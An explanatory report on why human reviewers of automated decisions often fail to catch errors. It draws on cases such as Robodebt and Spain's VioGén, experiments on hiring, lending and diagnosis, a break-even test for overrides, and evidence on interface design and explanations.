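# Remedies for weak human oversight of automated decisions

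## What is the human oversight problem, and what would count as solving it?

Automated decision-making is the use of software, with or without AI, to make or largely determine decisions, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a loan or which medical scan needs a closer look. Organisations often keep a person in the process, here called the reviewer. Human oversight means that the reviewer monitors the system and can step in to reduce the harm it may do. The reviewer can accept the system's output or override it by departing from it.

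For example, between 2016 and 2019 Australia used a system known as Robodebt to compare the income welfare recipients had reported with the income on file at the tax office. When the two figures differed, the system often generated a debt notice. Caseworkers were formally responsible for checking these notices and could in theory stop a wrong one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many caseworkers rubber-stamped the notices, passing them on without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

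The human oversight problem is the gap between what laws and organisations expect of people who review automated decisions and what those people achieve. Different targets would probably have helped in Australia. But research on automation gives reasons to expect that even diligent people will miss errors.

### Where the person stands

Human reviewers do quite different jobs. Some approve each output before it takes effect, which specialists call having a human in the loop. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a version of this for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. A language model reads each case file before payment and flags possible mistakes, and an experienced member of staff confirms or dismisses each flag. The simulation allows five minutes per flag and assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. It also shows how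 the set-up limits reviewers, who never check for undisclosed income because the documents contain no trace of it for the model to flag.

Other reviewers watch a system that acts by itself and intervene when something seems wrong (a human on the loop). People can also review decisions afterwards. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the record of a research seminar, lists reviewing a decision after an affected person has contested it as a separate form of human involvement. It also notes that monitoring may cover every output or only a sample.

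These choices affect which errors people can catch. If a person must approve every decision, someone sees each error, though perhaps only for seconds. Someone who only monitors the system has to notice errors unprompted. A reviewer responding to a complaint knows where to look, but the harm has usually begun, and errors that nobody contests remain. The EDPS considers review during operation the most consequential because the reviewer can still act before the output takes effect. Reviewing decisions one at a time can still miss some problems, such as when each of a lender's refusals looks defensible but the refusals fall mainly on one group of applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds two layers to real-time review: systemic oversight, in which people study aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight, in which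 they enforce legal and contractual duties.

People may also defer to software that an organisation describes as only advising them. In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers were left to decide between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS, they frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

### Why checking is hard

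*Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) traces the idea of the human in the loop to post-war research on aviation safety, and the division of labour behind it to a list of 11 statements that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. Fitts rated people higher on perception, judgement, improvisation and long-term memory, and machines higher on speed, power, computation, replication, simultaneous operations and short-term memory. The practical advice was to give each the tasks that suit it.

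Most reviewing calls for very little judgement, although that logic makes a person look like a natural check on a machine because the software counts and the reviewer judges. If a system is right 19 times out of 20, its reviewer spends nearly the whole day confirming correct outputs, and fast, uniform repetition is on the machine's half of Fitts's list. Critics whom Koulu cites call the list static and say that it ignores the organisation in which people and machines work. The EDPS also reports legal scholars' warning that a badly designed combination can join the weaknesses of both sides, with human slowness delaying the algorithm and human bias undoing its consistency.

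The classic account of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains that an irony in this sense is a solution that makes the problem it addresses bigger. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". These are mostly monitoring and emergency takeover, and people do both badly. Operators also lose practice, because the machine now does the easy part of the job that used to keep their skills up.

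Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it works. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because the operator cannot follow the computer's rules in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

This carries over only partly from a control room to a benefits office. A caseworker with enough time can open the file, compare a pay slip with the figure on the screen and telephone the claimant, so outputs based on documents can be checked, though the work is laborious. But a reviewer who sees a prediction, such as a high risk of reoffending, has no document to check it against and can again only ask whether the score looks acceptable.

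Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, makes the problem worse. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. When a system performs well, it is rational for reviewers to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called learned carelessness. Reviewers may well therefore watch a more reliable system less closely. People also make the opposite mistake, overriding correct outputs because they trust themselves too much or the system too little.

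When an error gets through, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility lands on someone who had little control over the system. The person takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the passengers. As Koulu reports, Elish drew on investigations of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where official accounts pointed to human error although system design and the interaction between crew and machine had contributed. Rules can produce the same outcome. Aviation certification counts only mechanical failure as the machine's fault, so when pilot and automation share control and nothing has broken, only the pilot can be at fault.

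### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what must be true of a reviewer for oversight to work. They take its main aim to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert it, the person knows about both the risk and the action, they are able to carry the action out, and they want to.

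Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking. The reviewer must be able to do so in practice, not just formally. In Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support from 2014 to 2019, advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it, according to the EDPS. Lawyers have a similar requirement, called meaningful human involvement, under which a decision counts as solely automated unless a person can really influence it.

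Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would lead to. Self-control is the reviewer's ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly. A racist reviewer who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. More ordinary conflicts also matter. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfairness in a hiring tool and also invite only the best candidates, but who can correct the unfairness only by inviting people the tool ranks lower. The EDPS classes Robodebt as a failure of intentions, because caseworkers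 could override the system but management had directed them towards another goal. It adds that organisations and system providers, not just reviewers, must create the conditions for effective oversight.

Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. This definition explains what is wrong with a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for an outcome despite lacking at least one of the three.

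The conditions are useful for diagnosis, but they can be met to varying degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the reviewer to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the reviewer to leave good outputs alone as well, and to do both well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. Much discussion of oversight stops at error detection, which is too early, as simple arithmetic shows.

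### A break-even test

For decisions with two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) splits the results into four groups, according to whether the system was right and whether the reviewer accepted its output. The final decision is correct when the reviewer accepts a right output or overrides a wrong one. Without a reviewer, every right output would have led to a correct decision, including those the reviewer overrode. The net gain in correct decisions from review is therefore the number of wrong outputs overridden minus the number of right outputs overridden.

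Three rates are enough to calculate it. Let e be the system's error rate. Let h be the hit rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the false override rate, the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review corrects a share h·e of all decisions and spoils a share f·(1 − e), so it improves accuracy only if

h·e > f·(1 − e)

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. Its reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions.

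| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong | 300 errors remain | 200 errors corrected | 500 |
| System right | 9,025 stay correct | 475 new errors | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,325 | 675 | 10,000 |

The reviewer corrects 200 errors but makes 475 new ones, so total errors rise from 500 to 775 and accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%. An agency that counted only the corrections would wrongly conclude that the review had reduced errors.

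The cause is that correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. At a 5% error rate there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so review reduces total errors only if the hit rate is more than 19 times the false override rate. With f at 5%, the reviewer would have to catch more than 95% of the errors. With h at 40%, f would have to stay below about 2.1%. The same reviewer, with h at 40% and f at 5%, helps when the system is worse. If the system errs in 20% of cases, the reviewer corrects 800 errors and makes 400, which reduces the total from 2,000 to 1,600. This reviewer does harm when the system's error rate is below about 11%. Improving the software can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, even before automation bias lowers the hit rate.

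Schoeffer and colleagues prove two general limits for systems that are right more often than not. A reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, so that h equals f, never improves average accuracy, however often they override. A reviewer whose override rate is more than twice the system's error rate always lowers accuracy, because more than half of the overrides must change correct outputs, even if every error is also overridden. At a 5% error rate, the limit is 10% of cases.

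Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore a poor remedy by itself. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the task with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can distinguish two kinds of case (sensitivity) from how readily the person reports one of them (response bias). A more suspicious reviewer has a different response bias and overrides more correct decisions as well as more wrong ones, so h and f both rise. Remedies generally have to improve sensitivity.

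Applying the test requires measuring both rates. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends evaluating responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, because overall accuracy mixes them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that organisations log whether a reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, needlessly changed a correct output or escalated an unclear case. Such a log needs an independent source of the right answer, which is expensive. In SNAP, state auditors provide one by re-examining a random sample of cases, interviewing the households again and collecting new information on their circumstances. Few workplaces could do this for every decision, and some can never learn the right answer, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

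The two-outcome assumption fails when the output is a sum of money, because a reviewer can rightly reject the system's figure but replace it with another wrong one. The hit rate must then count only overrides that produce the right answer.

### What accuracy leaves out

The test treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. In the example, review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error mattered more than about 2.4 times as much as each new one. That could easily be true if the corrected errors were families wrongly refused food benefits and the new ones were small overpayments. The calculation should also include staff time and give a weight to each kind of error. Choosing those weights is as much a political decision as a technical one.

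More accurate decisions are not necessarily fairer, either. Human review can reduce total errors while increasing errors for one group, which does not show up in an average. Sterz and colleagues also mention hoped-for benefits that error counts capture poorly, such as better handling of unusual individual cases and more room for ethical considerations and social norms.

Other arguments for human oversight do not depend on its results. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Koulu discusses, holds that a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt wants to protect the aspects of a person that cannot be counted or computed. Her view is close to an argument from dignity, that somebody should treat the claimant as more than data. Another aim is accountability, since a claimant can demand reasons from an official.

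These are good reasons to involve people, but weak reasons to accept a reviewer who fails the break-even test. A caseworker with seconds per file cannot properly consider a claimant's particular circumstances, and one who may not override the decision cannot be accountable for it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. This arrangement provides neither dignity nor accountability, and it also fails on accuracy. A less accurate process is easier to justify when the reviewer has time, knowledge and authority, and the public knowingly accepts some extra errors in return for human review.

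### What the literature proposes

People propose different remedies because they disagree about what is broken. Koulu compares several of these proposals. Saleema Amershi and colleagues think the problem is that AI systems are unpredictable and produce false positives and false negatives, so they propose guidelines for designing better interfaces. In the test's terms, a good interface would raise the hit rate without raising the false override rate.

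Drawing on control engineering, Sirajum Munir and colleagues want designers to treat the person as a component of the system and to build formal models of human behaviour into its feedback control. Such a system might predict when its reviewer is tiring and send fewer cases. Related work studies deferral, in which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

Marco Almada proposes "contestability by design", which would build legal safeguards for the people affected by decisions into the software from the beginning, rather than leaving everything to review afterwards. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it corrected. It is appealing because it brings in information that the reviewer may lack. For example, a welfare recipient who receives a debt notice knows what they earned.

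Iyad Rahwan sees a lack of commitment from society at large. Rahwan proposes "society-in-the-loop", in which the public, not just a single operator, would set and enforce the goals of algorithms that affect it. The proposal addresses who decides what counts as an error, a question that must be settled before the break-even formula can be applied.

Koulu doubts the other proposals' shared premise that the task is to make human control work. Koulu reads EU policy documents as still contrasting humans with machines, much as Fitts did, and as prescribing human control without regard to the research on its limits. Ben Green, who also doubts that individual reviewers can oversee algorithms adequately, proposes institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and its human checks with evidence and win democratic approval. For a benefits office, that evidence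 would have to include how often its own caseworkers catch the system's errors and how often they replace its correct decisions with wrong ones.

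## How well do people correct automated decisions today?

The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. Some reviewers accept nearly everything a system produces, while others override it constantly without benefit. A smaller group of studies, on child-welfare staff in one American county, found people who did catch a system's errors. The advantages they had over other reviewers matter for every remedy.

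### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran on people who hire and lend for a living. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They solved as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers therefore knew who was a productive worker and who was a reliable borrower.

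They then trained models to predict these results from an applicant's profile. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy from about 92% to 85% in lending and from 91% to 85% in hiring.

Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 participants worked alone, 474 saw grades from the fair AI, and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

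Even when the AI gave its strongest recommendation, participants followed it only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was the same for both AIs.

This explains two summaries from the Centre that seem to conflict. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reported that reviewers "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) called them "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of AI. Both statements are true because participants followed the two AIs to the same small extent. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they saw algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use a machine's advice) and not automation bias, although the second summary is easy to misread as a finding of deference.

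Participants did not benefit from ignoring the AI's advice. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compares the applicants participants chose with those the AI recommended.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the chosen borrower | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the AI's choice | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |
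| Sums solved by the chosen worker | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the AI's choice | n/a | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Participants working alone did no better than chance, and access to an AI did not help them. The AI's lead is probably overstated, because the researchers trained the models on the same small pool of applicants and held none back for testing. But the professionals' failure to beat chance does not depend on the quality of the models.

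### What happened to discrimination

The AI's advice still had some influence. Among similar applicants, a better grade from the AI raised the chance of selection enough to change who lost out.

Participants without an AI chose women in roughly 54% of otherwise equal pairings with men, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. With the fair AI, this slight lean towards women disappeared. With the generic AI, choices moved towards men, but the paper and the full report differ on how far. The paper describes a switch to discrimination against women, while the full report describes a smaller gender gap overall, with a clear reversal among male participants. Both report that the generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians, and that the fair AI did not change German participants' existing bias against Italians.

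Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' personal preferences influenced their choices about as much with a fair or a discriminatory AI as without one. They found no sign that prejudiced reviewers treated the fair AI's grade as a neutral baseline and then adjusted it more precisely towards the people they favoured, as some researchers had feared. Participants let through some of the discriminatory AI's bias and also added their own bias to the fair AI's advice.

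The experiment's set-up limits what it can show about a real bank or personnel department. Adding numbers for five minutes is unlike a real job, and participants in later workshops questioned the choice of applicant characteristics. In interviews, professionals said their strength was judging a particular person's situation and "soft" qualities. They couldn't do that in the experiment, because they were given the same six facts as the generic AI and never met an applicant.

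### Adding a person and losing accuracy

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of a reviewer's changes on a decision. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each pupil's profile listed nine facts, such as family status and favourite subject. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

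People who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Being allowed to change it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made participants more confident in their predictions. Sele and Chugunova describe the higher share as increased uptake, and it may partly explain why organisations like to promise human review. But participants were choosing between two equally good advisers, so the result does not measure their willingness to accept automation in general.

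People's changes made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when people had to leave the estimate alone and 18.0 when they could change it, a statistically significant difference. More worryingly, people changed the worst estimates less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off, and 64% of the better estimates. When they did change an estimate, they moved the bad ones by 9.6 percentiles on average and the better ones by 11.3.

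A plausible reason is that the model and the reviewer used the same nine facts about each pupil. A misleading profile distorts both the model's estimate and the reviewer's judgment, so the model's worst estimates will often look reasonable to the reviewer. Sele and Chugunova note that their participants were not experts and that access to other information might change the result. Participants also received no feedback during the experiment, so they could not learn which of their corrections had helped. Even so, most believed that a person should almost always monitor algorithms used for important decisions.

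### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Real reviewers often intervene far less. Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. In the version that most studies describe, an officer answers 35 questions, and the software weights and adds up the answers to assign the case one of five risk levels. The level determines how much protection the woman gets, from occasional follow-up calls to round-the-clock surveillance.

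Spanish police officers can raise the risk level that the VioGén algorithm assigns in a gender violence case, but they cannot lower it. They leave it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). This widely repeated figure comes from a 2014 study, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also notes. Officials gave the New York Times a similar figure ten years later, for an investigation that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

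The title refers to Lobna Hemid, who went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her case as low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, he killed her. The newspaper examined judicial reports on 98 women killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment, and found that 55 of them had been rated as negligible or low risk.

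Spain's Interior Ministry replied that such a count does not give an accurate picture of the system. Some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. Homicide is also hard to predict because it is very rare, at about 0.03% of the women assessed. The ministry credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks.

Women at the two lowest risk levels made up 56% of the victims in the 98 cases, but 87% of all active cases in 2021, according to figures that Eticas collected. The score therefore seems to separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, though it misses many of the dangerous ones. Officers would find it hard to spot these misses. Of the women whom VioGén placed at low risk, 14% reported further harm, so if an officer raised every low score, only about one in seven of those cases would involve further reported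 harm.

All these figures predate the current system, VioGén-2, which was introduced in October 2024 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) reports that VioGén-2 drops the "no risk" category and requires police to enter more detail. Low scores remain a problem. In March 2026 Madrid's regional government demanded a review of the new risk protocols because three of the last four women murdered in the region had a low-risk rating (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026).

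### Why 95% agreement does not prove rubber-stamping

Eticas reads the 95% agreement rate as a sign that officers are delegating their judgement to the software. That may well be right, but the rate alone is not enough to establish it, because how often a good reviewer should agree depends on how often the system is right. If a system errs in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time, but so does someone who overrides one case in 20 at random. Over 10,000 decisions, the perfect reviewer corrects all 500 errors, while the random one, on average, corrects 25 and introduces 475 new ones, leaving 950.

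In Spain, the rules also raise the agreement rate. An officer who thinks a score is too high cannot lower it, so the case counts as agreement. The officer fills in the questionnaire used to produce the score, so the score already includes some human judgement before the officer can override it. Elsewhere, people may agree because they lack real authority to change the decision, as with the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged changes.

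Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that oversight is good either. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected nearly half of the strongest recommendations, and Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63% of all estimates, but neither group improved the results. The EDPS accordingly defines oversight as effective when it improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or raising the quality of decisions.

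Changes in the agreement rate can be more informative than its level. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on VioGén's scores more heavily when the pandemic increased their workload. If the software did not become more accurate at the same time, officers were probably checking less. This increased reliance is better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 95% agreement rate. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

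Researchers can also give people outputs that the researchers know are wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements. Asking reviewers how much they rely on a system is less useful. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, how much people said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed its advice. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one could lead them to discriminate.

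### Judges who override often

Many American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or face a new arrest. Judges do not simply defer to these estimates. Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the reform changed how judges set bail, but the effect faded as they returned to their earlier habits.

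The judges' overrides also differed by race. The Kentucky law set a default of release without a cash payment for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could override it. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that they did so more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges' discretion therefore added a racial disparity to any already in the score.

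It is hard to tell whether such overrides are mistakes, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) with statistical methods that compare judges who receive similar cases but release different shares of them. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

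An average would have hidden that minority. The better judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to striking events. This suggests that the choice of reviewer matters a good deal, and that a court could learn from measuring each judge's overrides separately.

### Child-welfare staff who caught the errors

The best-known evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to send for investigation. A tool gives them a risk score based on public records. For a time, it miscalculated some inputs about families' past contact with child-welfare services, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores.

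De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the score that a worker had seen with the score that the tool should have shown. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that staff decisions matched the correct score better than the displayed one, which would not have happened if staff had been rubber-stamping. Staff often screened in calls despite a wrongly low score, because they drew on their own experience and other information.

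This is unusually good evidence because the staff were handling real allegations and did not know that anyone would study their response to errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people may behave differently with hypothetical calls in a laboratory. But these errors were relatively easy to catch, because the tool had miscalculated the family's history while staff could still read the correct history in the data system. Staff would have had much less to help them spot an error if the records had also been wrong, or if the tool had drawn a poor conclusion from the right facts.

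Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues later studied racial disparities in the same county. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), they analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the people who made them. If staff had followed the algorithm alone, the shares of Black and white children whose cases they screened in would have differed by 20 percentage points. The actual difference was 9 points. Staff said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

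A narrower gap does not by itself show that the individual decisions were more accurate. Some of the changes could have left children at risk if the families' actual circumstances differed, but the same changes would have spared people needless investigations if the algorithm was mainly reflecting heavier past surveillance of Black families. Still, discretion narrowed the gap here, and Albright found the opposite among Kentucky judges, so its effect on a disparity can depend on who exercises it.

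### What the pooled evidence shows

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small.

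The combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. A company that gives its staff an AI system may therefore see their decisions improve and conclude that the partnership works, even when the system would have done better without them. The first comparison is the relevant one when a reviewer's job is to correct the machine.

The results also varied by task. Combinations reduced performance where people had to choose between options, as most reviewers do, and looked more promising where people created something, such as a text. Only about a tenth of the measurements came from creative tasks, so the finding about them is less certain. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and few involved large language models.

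Medical trials have since tested such models, with results similar to those for the bankers who used the generic AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors using only conventional resources.

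A language model's errors can also mislead doctors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors were free to ignore the advice and to consult other sources. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, against about 85% for those who received sound advice.

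Neither trial shows how doctors would perform with the much stronger models of late 2026. Better models will presumably make fewer errors, but that does not make the remaining errors easier to spot. The break-even test also implies that fewer wrong overrides would be enough to cancel the benefit of correct ones.

### When people do add value

Whether people improve on an AI's decisions depends partly on whether they are better at the task than the AI. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the pair outperformed either one alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who know the task well can probably tell more easily which outputs to trust. As systems improve, it becomes harder for people to be better than them at the task.

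People who make worse decisions than a system on average can still improve its decisions if they have information it lacks. The Pennsylvania staff could read a family's true history, and the better judges apparently had other relevant information. The reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's and Sele and Chugunova's experiments had only what was on the screen. This difference in information fits the results well, though differences in skill and motivation may also have contributed. Before appointing a reviewer, an organisation can therefore ask what information that person will have that the software lacks.

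Gupta also stresses experience. The Pennsylvania staff had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived and could interpret the raw records without it. Gupta contrasts them with the pilots of the Air France flight, who had to take over when the autopilot disengaged and had no training in flying without it. If experience explains the good results, they may not last, since newer staff will never have worked without a score.

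Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. Many said they would put their employer's view ahead of their own idea of fairness, so feedback that covered only profit or speed could make their oversight worse.

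Information is useful only if someone has time to collect it. Lobna Hemid's neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school said they had seen signs of trouble. The neighbours and school administrators told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them.

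## Can a better interface help reviewers catch more errors?

A better interface can help reviewers catch errors, mainly by making wrong outputs quicker to check. But many features that people like don't help, and some make wrong outputs more persuasive. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments in which researchers changed what people saw or the order in which they saw it.

### What design guidelines have and have not shown

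*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), a paper mainly by Microsoft researchers, gives designers 18 rules. Several apply directly to review. A product should make clear how often it may be wrong, explain its actions, do less when its uncertainty is high, and make its output easy to dismiss or correct. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, disclosing error rates and explaining actions should improve a reviewer's epistemic access, while easy correction adds to their causal power.

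Amershi and colleagues collected 168 recommendations from industry and research and condensed them into a shorter set of guidelines. They then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples in 20 popular products, such as music apps, e-mail and navigation. The practitioners found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one, and they rated how clear each guideline was. This shows that designers can understand the guidelines and recognise them in ordinary software, but not that following them helps anyone catch a mistake. An early draft also had separate guidelines about telling users when to take control and about falling back to a person. The team found few examples of either and merged both into the guideline about uncertainty, although they were the closest to human oversight.

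In a larger follow-up, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) had 1,300 people read descriptions of fictional office software that either followed or broke a guideline. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which analyses the same experiments, reports that people generally saw the products that followed the guidelines as more useful. Li and colleagues left out high-stakes products such as healthcare applications because they thought experts should evaluate those. They measured preference, trust and user experience, but not error detection. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* website now offers a workbook and a library of design examples, which may well lead to more pleasant software. That doesn't mean a caseworker using the software would stop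 more wrong decisions, a question researchers have mostly studied one feature at a time.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer judge the system's reasons as well as its answer. If the reasons are bad, the reviewer should notice and override the answer.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with three online tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from an American law-school admission test. Around 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the law questions. The AI was right 84% of the time on reviews and 65% on law questions, roughly as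 often as people working alone.

Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. For beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with the simplest kind. Overall accuracy changed little because explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help people when the AI was right but, in two of the three tasks, made them less accurate when it was wrong. In those two tasks, people became more willing to accept any output. Book reviews were the exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help.

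The explanations may have failed to expose errors because few participants used them to check the AI's reasoning. Of those who said they had used the explanations, only 17% in the review tasks and 2% on the law questions said they had used them this way. About 30% in the review tasks said they had used the highlights to read faster.

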